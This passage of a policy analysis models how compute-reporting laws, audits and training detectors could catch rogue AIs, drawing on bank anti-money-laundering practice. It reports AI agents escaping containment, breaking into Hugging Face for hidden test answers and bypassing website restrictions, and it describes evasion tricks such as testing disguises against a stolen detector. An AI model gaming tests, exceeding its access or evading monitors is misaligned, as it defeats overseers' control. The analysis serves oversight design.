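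A rogue AI may not train any models. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. It broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the hidden answers to its test, according to Scientific American. Hugging Face said the attack consisted of many thousands of small actions spread over a large number of short-lived computing environments. A system built to detect training would have found nothing. Hugging Face noticed the attack itself, with help from its own AI, much as a hospital notices that its $900,000 went to the wrong account.

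Even this case is a doubtful example of what a monitor should look for. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the agent was rogue because it went far beyond what OpenAI intended, not because it had developed malicious goals. Most of the other known incidents of 2026 also involved agents that went too far with an assigned task. No public case involves an AI secretly renting a data centre to train its successor.

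That is fortunate, but it makes a monitor almost impossible to calibrate. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95 percent sure that a monitor catches at least 90 percent of rogue AIs. If the monitor never misses, the regulator needs the smallest n for which

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which is 29 cases. With only three cases, all of them caught, the regulator could not rule out a detection rate as low as 37 percent. Banks have little feedback, but American courts do convict roughly a thousand people of money laundering every year, and a bank can study how they moved their money.

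Researchers can invent rogue AIs to test monitoring against, as Rahman and Tajdari invented evaders. The drawback is that these AIs would behave as their programmers expected, like the simulated launderers in Project Aurora.

### The developer's own chips

A money launderer has to use a bank, which is a separate company with its own reasons to obey the law, whereas leading AI developers run much of their own compute. Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records as the most readily available monitoring tool today, but those records don't cover chips that a developer owns and uses itself, which is where an AI that got out of control would start.

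The training detectors would help little there, because a company that trains models every day would set them off every day. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method would also detect permitted training. The method doesn't show which run produced a rhythm or how large the run is. An AI that secretly used 2 percent of a developer's chips would be hidden among lawful runs that produce the same signal.

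Scher and Thiergart describe a method that could work better here, which resembles auditing a company's books. The data centre keeps a register of what every chip has done, inspectors check samples of it, and the operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips can account for 98 percent of their time. The remaining 2 percent equals 2,000 chips, which at the speed assumed earlier could perform

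2,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds = about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

in a month, a third of the training run in the first example. The books would have to be very accurate.

Checking them without trusting the developer requires either inspectors with a lot of access or chips that keep tamper-proof records. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Until then, an outside regulator would depend largely on what the developer chooses to record.

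### The same threshold catches less each year

Inflation makes the $10,000 cash threshold catch more transactions over time. A fixed compute threshold also catches more harmless customers as they use more compute. But it misses more dangerous customers, because better algorithms let them build an equally capable model with fewer operations.

Parshall's figures show how much this could matter for inspections. Parshall assumes that an evader has two years and hides 16-chip clusters behind the meters of larger businesses, and that inspectors visit such businesses at random and always recognise a cluster.

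| Operations needed | Hidden clusters | Inspections a year for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 |

A smaller project has fewer clusters for inspectors to find by chance. Parshall estimates that algorithmic efficiency currently triples each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and the inspectors would have nine times as much work. If an international agreement slowed progress to 50 percent a year, as Parshall assumes it would, the same tenfold reduction would take almost six years.

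Chips also need less electricity each year to do the same work. Scher and Thiergart cite an efficiency improvement of about 1.6 times a year, which gradually weakens every monitoring method that relies on power use.

### An evader that can study the monitor

Launderers can't see how a bank's software scores them, and they usually learn of a mistake only when the police arrive. The evader in the last round of Rahman and Tajdari's experiment knew much more about the detector it faced. In one trick, it split four seconds of training across two five-second windows, so that training filled less than half of each. In another, it ran a copy of the detector alongside the training and switched to other work whenever the copy put the probability of training at 30 percent or more. The most successful of these tricks escaped detection 94 percent of the time, until the researchers retrained the detector.

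An AI with a stolen copy of the detector could test thousands of disguises against it before using one. Rahman and Tajdari call such a theft a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the detector from the regulator. But the most advanced AIs are good at finding security flaws, so a regulator should probably plan for this.

A monitor can catch evaders without keeping its method secret. In the study by Kimpson and colleagues, the simulated operator knew the method, its settings and its alarm threshold, and most disguises still failed. A monitor that relies on a physical necessity, such as the need for chips to exchange results, gives an evader less to exploit than one that relies on patterns in past data. However, that necessity applies to only one way of training, and the study excludes runs that don't keep their chips synchronised.

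Scher and Thiergart expect that AIs as capable as human experts would make many of today's proposals ineffective. They point out that hacking operations that now require a thousand skilled people, and that very few governments could mount, might become common. AIs could also help defend the monitors by testing and updating them. But hardware is slow to replace, and an AI that guards a monitoring system could sabotage it if the AI's goals conflict with the system's purpose.

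### When one miss is too many

A bank that catches 19 out of 20 launderers is doing wonderfully, and a report filed today may still help convict the last one in 2031. If a single missed AI could take over permanently, the same monitor looks much worse. The chance of catching every one of n independent attempts, when the monitor catches each with probability s, is

sⁿ.

A monitor with a 95 percent detection rate has a 36 percent chance of stopping all of 20 attempts. To raise that chance to 95 percent, it would need a detection rate of 99.7 percent. None of the detectors described here comes close to that rate against a new and clever disguise.

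Deterrence fails for a related reason. Parshall uses a simple rule from the theory of arms inspections, in which a rational evader goes ahead if

chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty).

A launderer who could gain $1 million and fears a punishment as bad as losing $4 million will stop once the chance of being caught reaches 20 percent. An AI that expects its developer to shut it down or retrain it anyway has little to lose, so the chance of being caught might have to be close to 100 percent to deter it. No one could punish it after a successful takeover.

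The argument is strongest for a fast takeover. An AI that rented chips undetected would still have to do many other things that somebody could notice before humans lost control for good. Early attempts might also be clumsy. Scher and Thiergart imagine a rogue AI that copies itself to many rented servers and kills hundreds of people in a cyberattack, after which governments find and delete every copy. An archive of rental records would be extremely useful in that case, but useless if a takeover left nobody able to consult it.

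### Thirty-five seconds

The Ohio importer's bank had almost three months to file its report. A monitor meant to stop a rogue AI has to work much faster, and the detection studies suggest that the measurement itself need not be slow. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings lasted five seconds. Kimpson and colleagues used five-minute windows, but when runs used the most effective disguise, they detected only 44 percent within an hour.

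Developers can already act about this fast on their own machines. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all the model workloads in the company's research and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, includes the system among the safeguards it covers.

The 35 seconds start when a person decides to intervene or an automatic rule triggers an intervention. Much more time can pass before and after that point. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed,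 and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. If somebody had decided immediately to stop the run and the shutdown had worked, it could have ended after about 19 minutes.

OpenAI says it built the new system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if the new system itself goes down. This is the right response to the September failure, though only use will show whether it works. The system covers only OpenAI's own research machines. If a model copied itself to a rented server, OpenAI would have to find which cloud company owned it and ask that company to cut off the account.

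A cloud company could build a similar switch for its customers. Before using it, the company would want more certainty than a bank needs to file a suspicion report, and would have less time to reach that certainty. A needless report doesn't stop the payment, but halting a large training run by mistake would immediately delay the customer's work and cost the customer money.

Whoever controls the machines, then, has to respond first to a fast-moving AI, and can only report to the government afterward. The government still has good reason to demand a report. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics website in June 2026, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, but the Australian government could not check for itself until then.

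## What would a compute-reporting regime produce under different designs?

A law on computing power could require reports on a few hundred very large users, or on everyone who rents an AI chip. It could also skip routine reports and instead require cloud companies to keep records and answer the government's questions. These designs would produce very different numbers of false alarms and catch different kinds of rogue AI.

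No such system has produced results yet, so the projections here combine published figures with assumptions. The basic sum is easy to redo with other numbers:

false alarms a year = innocent customers × reviews a year × false-alarm rate

An alarm here means that a customer looks as if it might be a rogue AI, perhaps because nobody can confirm who owns the customer or because its use of computing power doesn't fit its stated purpose. Training a model can't be enough to trigger an alarm, since many of the largest customers do that lawfully all year.

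### A register of the largest users

Suppose a register covers 200 customers, somebody reviews each of them every quarter, and each review wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent ones. That gives

200 × 4 × 0.01 = 8 false alarms a year.

One official could look into all eight personally.

Both the 200 and the 1 percent are assumptions, and 200 is probably too high if the register covers only companies that train very large models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers, seven of them American. A register of 12 would produce one false alarm about every two years. However, the list includes only disclosed models, and Epoch AI couldn't rule out another 22. A register might also have to include companies that run models at very large scale without training any.

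The United States came fairly close to having such a register in September 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from companies that develop very large models or own very large computing clusters. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the reporting thresholds as 10²⁶ operations for a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster, or about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at their rated speed. According to the law firm Hinckley Allen, the department expected the rule to affect only a small number of "well-resourced technology companies".

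The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), would have required more than a bank puts in a cash report. Companies would have described the past quarter and their plans for the next six months, and submitted the results of safety tests, including tests of whether a model could copy itself. A company that no longer met the criteria would have kept filing until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed. But the companies would have reported on themselves, and the proposal was based on the executive order that President Trump revoked four months later.

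### Suspicion reports on everyone

Now suppose that every company renting out AI chips must watch all its customers and report suspicious ones. With a million accounts, monthly reviews and the same 1 percent,

1,000,000 × 12 × 0.01 = 120,000 false alarms a year.

If a tenth of these became reports, and each report took the 21.41 hours that large banks spend, the work would come to

12,000 × 21.41 = about 257,000 staff hours,

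or 124 people working full time.

That estimate may be too high, because the banks' 21.41 hours per report include time spent on roughly 25 alerts, while this projection assumes only ten alerts per report. At 47 minutes per alert and two hours per report, the total falls to about 118,000 hours. The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that providers report at most 1.2 percent of their customers a year. The 19 large banks discussed earlier reported about 6 percent of the customers they considered high-risk.

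Either way, the workload is smaller than the 120,000 suggests. Those 19 banks employed over 14,000 people on compliance. FinCEN receives 4.8 million suspicious activity reports a year and, according to Egan and Heim, had funding for 350 staff in the 2024 budget. 12,000 reports would be 0.25 percent of FinCEN's annual total. If an office had 50 people to read them, each would get about one report per working day. Broad reporting would not necessarily overwhelm the government, as bank reporting has.

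The million accounts are the weakest input, because no public count of these customers seems to exist. Better figures exist for the companies that would have to do the monitoring. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 providers of GPUs, the kind of chip most AI runs on. The commercial directory viabandwidth (2026) lists 588, though it had used network evidence to verify only 157 of them as direct operators. Resellers add to the total. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers would also have covered foreign resellers of American cloud services (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024).

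The number of providers matters because a rogue AI needs only one careless company. If each of 209 providers independently had a 99 percent chance of doing its checks properly, the chance that all of them did would be

0.99²⁰⁹ = 12 percent.

### Records on request

Under a third design, providers don't routinely send the government anything. They keep records of customers' names, payments and chip-hours for several years and search them when an agency asks, much as banks do under Section 314(a). The agency might name a suspect or describe a pattern, such as all customers who opened an account in the past month, rent more than 100 chips and pay in cryptocurrency.

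Suppose the government sends 100 queries a year to each of 209 providers, which makes 20,900 searches. Most of the banks discussed earlier needed an hour or less to search for a list of names, while a credit union that searched by hand needed eight hours. At those rates, the compute providers would spend up to 20,900 hours a year with suitable software and about 167,000 without it. The law should probably prescribe a common format for the records.

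A query about a named suspect produces few false alarms, mostly people or companies with similar names, while the number from a pattern query depends on how broadly the pattern is defined. If the pattern fits 1 percent of a million accounts, the agency receives 10,000 names, the same as a month of alarms under broad reporting. If it fits 0.01 percent, the agency receives 100. An official who gets too many names can narrow the query the same day. But a pattern query searches the records of customers whom nobody suspects, so legislators might reasonably want a judge to approve each such query.

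The table shows how the projections change when published figures replace the assumptions.

| Input | Value used | Nearest published figure | Result with that figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers on the register | 200 (assumed) | 12 developers above 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.5 false alarms a year |
| Accounts renting AI chips | 1 million (assumed) | None | Unknown |
| False-alarm rate per review | 1% (assumed) | 3.06%, for detecting training only | 24 a year for the register, 367,000 for broad reporting |
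| Share of alarms reported | 10% (assumed) | 4% at 19 banks | 4,800 reports, about 103,000 hours |
| Hours per report | 21.41 (published, for banks) | Same | About 257,000 hours |
| Providers to query | 209 (published) | 588 in a broader directory | 58,800 searches a year |
| Queries a year | 100 (assumed) | 1,065 requests to banks in fiscal 2025 | About 223,000 searches a year |

### Which rogue AI would each design catch?

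Consider an AI that openly rents 10,000 chips through one front company and trains a successor in 17 days. Both the register and broad reporting would cover it. Suppose a review raises an alarm in 50 to 90 percent of such cases, and staff then recognise 50 to 90 percent of the real ones. The chance of catching the AI is between

0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent.

Nobody has measured either rate for a rogue AI, hence the wide range.

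The AI may also finish training before a review takes place. A 17-day training run has a 19 percent chance (17/91) of including a quarterly review date and a 57 percent chance (17/30) of including a monthly one. This lowers the chance of catching the AI during training to between 5 and 15 percent for the register, and between 14 and 46 percent for broad reporting. Even these figures assume that staff settle every alarm on the day it appears.

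The register could avoid most of this problem by reviewing each customer before it gets the chips, as Egan and Heim propose for customers approaching their threshold. For 200 customers, that would take very little time. A bank spends about half an hour checking a new personal account. At that rate, checking a million accounts would take 500,000 hours, about twice as long as all the monitoring.

An AI that splits its use would not appear on the register at all. Neither would one that openly rented only 500 chips. Broad reporting has some chance of catching the splitter. Suppose the AI runs copies of itself in 50 small accounts for a year, each under a different company name, and each account looks no stranger than an innocent one. The providers review these accounts 600 times, and at a rate of 1 percent they can expect six alarms. The AI will therefore almost certainly set off an alarm, but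 the reviewer will see one small, ordinary-looking customer. If a reviewer recognises r of these cases, the chance of catching at least one account is

1 − (1 − 0.01r)⁶⁰⁰,

which is 6 percent if r is 1 percent and 26 percent if r is 5 percent.

Catching one account would leave 49 running. Finding the others would require learning who controls them, and the U.S. Treasury no longer collects ownership information from American companies.

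If records were available only on request, investigators would find neither AI until somebody had a reason to ask. That reason might come from a hacked company, a bank or an employee of the developer. If a useful clue appears in 10 to 50 percent of cases, and the records then lead to the open renter's account 90 percent of the time, the chance of finding that account is 9 to 45 percent. For the splitter, the records might lead to the accounts only 20 to 60 percent of the time, which gives a chance of 2 to 30 percent. The clue would usually arrive after the damage, but in the splitter's case the records could help investigators find the other accounts.

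None of the three designs would do much about an AI that uses its developer's own chips. In that case, a cloud company has no rental to report. A register would include the developer, but the developer can report only what it has noticed. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies might monitor their internal use in line with the scheme, but they leave the details to further research.

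Audits could make a difference here. Suppose the AI uses 2 percent of a developer's chips and disguises its work in the logs. Inspectors pick 100 chip-days at random, meaning one chip's work on one day, and see through half of the false entries they meet. They have a

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 percent

chance of finding at least one. But this works only if the AI can't alter the logs, which is a lot to assume about a system that is good at hacking.

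| Design | Rents 10,000 chips openly for 17 days | Splits its use over 50 accounts for a year | Uses its developer's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register, quarterly review | 25–81%, but only 5–15% during the run | 0% | About 0%, more with audits |
| Register, check before access | 25–81%, before the run | 0% | About 0%, more with audits |
| Broad reporting, monthly review | 25–81%, but only 14–46% during the run | 6–26% for at least one account | About 0% |
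| Records on request | 9–45%, usually afterwards | 2–30%, usually afterwards | About 0% |

The percentages in this table depend on assumed detection rates. The zeros are more reliable because they follow from whom each law would cover.

### If nobody updates the threshold

The $10,000 cash-reporting threshold set in 1972 would be $72,880 in 2023 prices. GAO thinks inflation may have contributed to a 62 percent rise in filings since fiscal year 2002.

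A compute threshold would go out of date much faster than a dollar threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes in its middle scenario that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow 7.3-fold in about 16 months, while prices took 51 years to rise that much.

In the same scenario, about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. If the register grew in proportion, it would go from 200 customers to nearly 1,600, and from eight false alarms to 63. A small office could still handle that, but its officials would no longer know every customer. The forecast is very uncertain: Epoch AI's cautious scenario has 61 models by 2030, and its aggressive one has 528.

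Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 45 and 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, up from two in April 2025. They used the same database as Epoch AI, so the broad agreement between the two forecasts is only weak confirmation. Both forecasts count models rather than developers, and one developer may have several.

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run and covers every model within a factor of ten of it. Their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would keep the register small but could make it useless against a rogue AI. If the threshold starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and grows 4.6-fold a year, it would be almost 10²⁸ after three years. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, as Parshall estimates, a model as capable as today's 10²⁶ one would by then need only about 4 × 10²⁴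 FLOP. The threshold would be roughly 2,600 times too high to cover it.

A fixed threshold would also miss that model, though by a factor of 27. To keep catching it, the government would have to lower the threshold every year and cover a rapidly growing number of customers. Egan and Heim suggest this might not be necessary, because society may become better at coping with models of a given ability. That is a reasonable hope for some dangers, such as fake news stories, but less so for an AI that copies itself, unless defences improve as quickly as the algorithms.

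Broad reporting has no threshold to go out of date, but the number of reports grows with the market. If the number of accounts doubled every year, the 120,000 false alarms would become 960,000 in three years. Records on request would work best as the market changes, because officials choose new limits with each query.

A compute-reporting law could set a date for reviewing its threshold. Congress is considering this for cash reports after more than 50 years. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) describes a Senate bill that would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. A House version, *H.R. 1799* (U.S. Congress, 2026), came out of committee in March 2026. Roland reported in July that the Treasury might raise the threshold itself, although it had left this change out of a related rule proposal.

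Five years between reviews would be far too long for a compute threshold. If the largest training run grew 4.6-fold a year, it would become about 2,000 times larger in that time. A yearly review seems about right. Ansari points out that the European Union's AI Act lets officials change its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but contains no formula for adjusting it automatically.

A yearly review gives the industry a chance every year to lobby for a higher threshold, and it keeps companies near the threshold from planning far ahead. The law could partly address the lobbying by lowering the threshold automatically whenever officials missed a review. Companies would then want the review to happen, and would have to argue openly for a higher threshold.

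### Fines, fees and feedback

Broad reporting is the design most likely to produce defensive filing. If the law fined providers for every missed case, they might forward all 120,000 alarms. At 47 minutes per alarm and two hours per report, their work would rise from 118,000 hours to about 334,000. Each of the government's 50 readers would have ten reports a day instead of one, and most of the added reports would concern customers the provider considered innocent.

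Lawmakers could instead punish providers only for systemic failures, such as not monitoring at all. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would do much the same for banks, and would require regulators to consult FinCEN before taking certain actions. In June 2026, according to Orrick, some members of Congress complained that the current approach pushes banks' resources into "liability mitigation".

Penalizing only systemic failures is harder to defend for compute. A provider can have excellent procedures and still rent chips to the one AI the regime was meant to catch. It is also hard to call a failure systemic when a provider has only three customers, as some do. A sensible compromise would be to fine providers for every failure to register a large customer, which an inspector can prove from the books, and to be lenient about honest misjudgments of small ones.

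A charge for each report would also discourage defensive filing. At the $450 used earlier to illustrate Takáts's idea, 12,000 reports would cost providers $5.4 million and 120,000 would cost $54 million. That difference might lead a company to drop its weakest cases. But the charge should not deter a small provider with a real worry about a customer, so the government could give each provider a free allowance, for example one report per 100 accounts a year, and charge only above it. In this projection, a provider that reported every alarm would file about 12 reports per 100 accounts, and one that reported a tenth of them would slightly exceed the allowance. A charge would serve no purpose on a register with eight false alarms a year.

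Feedback would take little staff time by comparison. If an official spent an hour grading each of 12,000 reports and sent the grade back, the work would occupy about six people. Banks still don't get this feedback, and FinCEN has yet to set proper measures of how useful even its cash reports are. GAO recommended in December 2024 that it do so. FinCEN agreed and was working on a contract for a possible survey, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. Designing such measures for a compute-reporting regime would be much easier before the first report arrives.

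Officials would have difficulty grading providers' reports because nobody would know the right grades. Police can sometimes confirm that a bank customer laundered money. With no confirmed rogue AI to study, officials could only tell providers which reports they had found convincing, and providers would learn to write convincing reports. An AI that read a provider's email could also learn from the grades.

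Graded responses are the easiest of these choices to justify with the numbers. With monthly reviews and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the share of innocent customers who set off at least one alarm in a year is

1 − 0.99¹² = 11 percent,

if each month's alarms are independent. Automatic suspension would therefore cut off about 114,000 innocent customers a year, including some hospitals.

A provider has plenty of options milder than suspending or closing an account. According to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule*, under the January 2024 proposal a provider that couldn't verify a customer's identity could refuse the account, allow a temporary and restricted one, monitor the customer more closely, or close the account. If an alarm concerned a rogue AI, the provider might first block the account from adding chips, then telephone the customer, then limit the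 account's external connections, and only then suspend the account.

Each step gives a real rogue AI more time and possibly a warning. An AI that noticed new restrictions could move to another provider within hours. The provider should therefore be able to skip steps when the evidence is strong, and the first step should be one that ordinary customers might also face. Cloud companies already limit how many chips a new customer can rent, so keeping a customer at that limit for another week would not reveal much.

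### Can one catch justify 120,000 false alarms?

Egan and Heim reject monitoring on this scale, arguing that a threshold low enough to cover all AI models would produce too much information to be useful and would burden the industry. Supporters of broad reporting can answer that a single detection might justify all the reporting.

The supporters have a strong case on cost. At an assumed $100 an hour, 257,000 hours of staff time cost about $26 million a year. If catching one rogue AI prevented $10 billion of damage, one catch every 390 years would cover that cost. This calculation leaves out the harm to innocent customers, but even if that harm were ten times the staff cost, one catch every 35 years would be enough. If the damage might include a permanent takeover, almost any realistic number of false alarms looks acceptable.

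Recognising the real alarm is harder. Suppose one rogue AI and 120,000 innocent customers set off alarms each year. Each of the 124 reviewers would handle about 970 alarms a year and would work for 124 years, on average, before seeing one caused by a rogue AI.

Suppose also that the government can properly investigate 100 customers a year. The staff must then pass on no more than 100 innocent customers, or one in 1,200. A reviewer who wrongly suspects 5 percent of them, the rate used in the earlier bank example, would pass on 6,000.

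Several reviews in a row could do it, as in the largest banks. The table assumes that each review passes on 90 percent of real cases and 5 percent of innocent ones. The hours per case are also assumptions, except for the 47 minutes.

| Level | Innocent customers reviewed | Time per case | Total hours | Innocent customers passed on | Chance that the rogue AI is still in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
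| 1 | 120,000 | 47 minutes | 94,000 | 6,000 | 90% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 10 hours | 60,000 | 300 | 81% |
| 3 | 300 | 100 hours | 30,000 | 15 | 73% |

The total of 184,000 hours is less than the 257,000 originally projected. So the supporters' argument holds here too, provided that staff at each level learn something the previous level didn't know. Staff at level 2 might telephone the directors to check that they exist, and staff at level 3 might visit the company and ask to see what the chips are producing.

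Reviewers would also need practice, because people who close innocent cases all year will tend to close the next one. The government could plant 1,200 fake cases of rogue AIs among the alarms each year, about ten per reviewer, which would add only 1 percent to the first level's work. Airports test their screeners similarly, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of harmless bags. The government's tests would measure how many planted cases each level misses, though a real rogue AI might behave differently from the planted ones. Without such tests, an office that found nothing for five years couldn't tell whether it had missed rogue AIs or there had been none.

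The staff would also have to work quickly. If providers reviewed every account on the first of the month, 10,000 alarms would arrive together, and a staff hired for the average workload would need most of the month to clear them. A 17-day training run could finish before the staff looked at its alarm. Reviewing a thirtieth of the accounts each day would cut the wait for a first look to about a day, without additional staff. The AI could still train for up to a month before its account was reviewed, so providers should review new customers and sudden large orders first.
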